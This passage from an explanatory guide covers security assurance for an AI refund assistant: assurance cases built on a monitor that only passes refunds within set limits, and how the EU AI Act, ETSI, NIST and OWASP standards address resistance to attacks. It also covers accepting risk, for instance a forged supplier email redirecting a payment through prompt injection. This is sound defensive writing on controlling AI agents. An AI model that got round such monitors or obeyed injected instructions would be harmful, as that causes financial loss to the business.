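The shop now has to explain how its code reviews, test results, permissions and audits support the requirements. An assurance case is a written argument that does this. It starts from a requirement, divides it into smaller claims that together imply it, and gives evidence for each. It also records the assumptions and what would make each claim false. In Zave and Jackson's terms, it gives the reasons to believe the domain assumptions $D$ and to believe that the components meet their specifications $S$.

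For I1, the argument could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the monitor can make the payment service pay | The service's settings; test calls from every other account | An old account that nobody closed |
| The monitor passes only requests that satisfy I1 | Code review; tests with forbidden amounts and payees, and with simultaneous requests | A mistake that the reviewers missed |
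| The assistant cannot change orders, cards or approvals | The permissions on the database | A new tool with permission to write |
| Staff approve only refunds they have checked | Invented requests that managers plant each month | Overwork, or a sudden rise in requests |
| The card on record belongs to the payer | Tests of the checkout software | A fault at the checkout |

This argument does not rely on the model's attack success rate, so a new attack that defeats the model would not weaken the case for I1. The fourth claim is the weakest because it depends on people's attention, so the shop should work on that claim next.

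For I2, the shop can't claim that the classifier is always right, so the top claim of the argument has to be about money, for instance that false photographs cost less than 2,000 euros a quarter in normal times and never more than 1,000 euros a day. The random audit supports the quarterly limit, and the monitor's cap supports the daily one. The testers' rate of 2 percent matters less to the argument, but it helps the shop compare classifiers and notice when a new version is worse.

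An assurance case can mislead if its writers want approval and collect only favourable evidence, so someone outside the project should read it and try to refute each claim. Each piece of evidence also needs an expiry date or a condition, such as "until the classifier changes". Otherwise, tests of a model that the shop no longer uses will remain in the case as evidence.

### What law and standards require

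Four texts show what outside authorities expect of such a system. They differ in whether they require a result, such as resistance to attack, or reasonable measures to achieve it.

| Text | Status | Where the duty falls | Result or measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | High-risk systems | A result, which measures suited to the risk must support |
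| ETSI EN 304 223 | European standard since December 2025 | Organisations, for both models and systems | Mostly measures |
| NIST's control overlays | In preparation | Systems and their components | Measures |
| OWASP's AISVS 1.0 | Published; voluntary | Models and systems | Controls that an auditor can test |

Under the EU's law, as given in the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". The duty falls on the system, so a provider may meet it with components outside the model. Read alone, the quoted sentence requires a result that no learned classifier can guarantee. The article's next sentence is more modest and requires technical solutions appropriate to the circumstances and risks. The law firm Lewis Silkin therefore sees an element of proportionality in the obligation.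 Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* lists the strength of a system's protection among the points that need to be assessed in context.

This leaves a provider without a definite target. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) compares the provisions with research on machine learning and identifies shortcomings in them. It also examines Article 55, which places separate duties on providers of some general-purpose models. European law addresses both systems and models, though in different articles and for different companies.

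An amendment known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. National Law Review reports that it postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems inside products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The refund assistant probably falls outside these categories, but a model that a college used to rank applicants would probably be covered.

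ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) applies more widely. ETSI, a European standards organisation, first published it in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, with 13 principles. On 8 December 2025, ETSI adopted its successor, EN 304 223, as a European standard. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the new standard and withdraw conflicting ones. Such a standard normally becomes binding only if a law or contract refers to it.

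One provision comes close to requiring a result: developers and operators "shall" ensure that systems are designed to "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". But another provision states that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. The two are consistent only if "withstand" means that the system limits the harm when an attack on the model succeeds. Most other provisions prescribe activities, such as threat modelling, logging and incident planning. Organisations must rerun evaluations on released models that they intend to use. They "should" also repeat the security tests after a major update, but this is a recommendation, not a requirement.

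In the United States, NIST is preparing overlays, which select and adapt security controls from its general catalogue, SP 800-53, for particular kinds of system. On 20 October 2026, following an executive order on terminology, it renamed the project from "Securing AI Systems" to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive models in January 2026, but the project's page lists no complete draft. The five planned overlays cover uses such as a language-model assistant, a single agent and several agents together. They are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information in each use, which places the duty mainly on the system, although they also cover model weights.

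The most detailed of the four is the *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* from OWASP, a non-profit community of security specialists. Version 1.0 contains 191 requirements in 12 chapters, each written so that it can be checked. OWASP recommends at least the second of the standard's three levels for most systems in use. Many requirements concern the system as a whole. Beard, in *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, mentions limits on an agent's work, human approval for high-impact actions, and a switch to stop the agent.

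Other requirements concern the model. A March 2026 working draft of the chapter on *Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance* called for adaptive attacks at the third level, to confirm that robustness had not measurably declined between releases. It called for formal verification only where the model's architecture supports it. It also required a particular test result, that membership inference does hardly better than guessing. The final version may word these requirements differently. OWASP does not present the standard as a framework for managing risk, so an auditor can use it to check whether the shop has a refund limit, but not whether 50 euros is the right limit.

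Neither Article 15 nor ETSI's standard sets an acceptable attack success rate, and the OWASP draft left thresholds to each organisation. A company that follows all three must still decide for itself whether a 2 percent success rate is acceptable.

### Accepting the risk or choosing another design

Someone who can answer for the loss should decide whether to accept the risk. For the refund assistant, this might be the finance director, since the developers don't control the budget that would cover a mistake. She signs a short statement that the shop accepts a possible loss of up to 1,000 euros a day through unapproved refunds until the end of the trial. The statement lapses if the limits, the tools or the model change. David C stresses that risk owners must understand that no product can remove prompt injection completely, or they may sign believing that a later purchase will remove it.

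If no owner can accept the remaining risk, the use may not suit a language model, as David C advises. ETSI similarly requires developers to assess security risks when they decide whether to create an AI system at all. The shop loses less if it asks this question before it has built anything and promised customers a faster service.

The remaining risk is acceptable if some limit keeps the possible loss bearable for the owner and still leaves the system useful. Small refunds meet this test. Suppose the shop also wants the assistant to read emails from suppliers and update their bank details. A single forged email could redirect the payment of a 200,000-euro invoice. A cap of 50 euros would block every real invoice, and an attack success rate of 0.2 percent would still be far too high for a loss that large. If staff telephoned the supplier before each change, the risk would be acceptable, but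 the model would save them only a minute of typing. The shop would do better to have suppliers enter new details in an ordinary web form and keep the telephone call.
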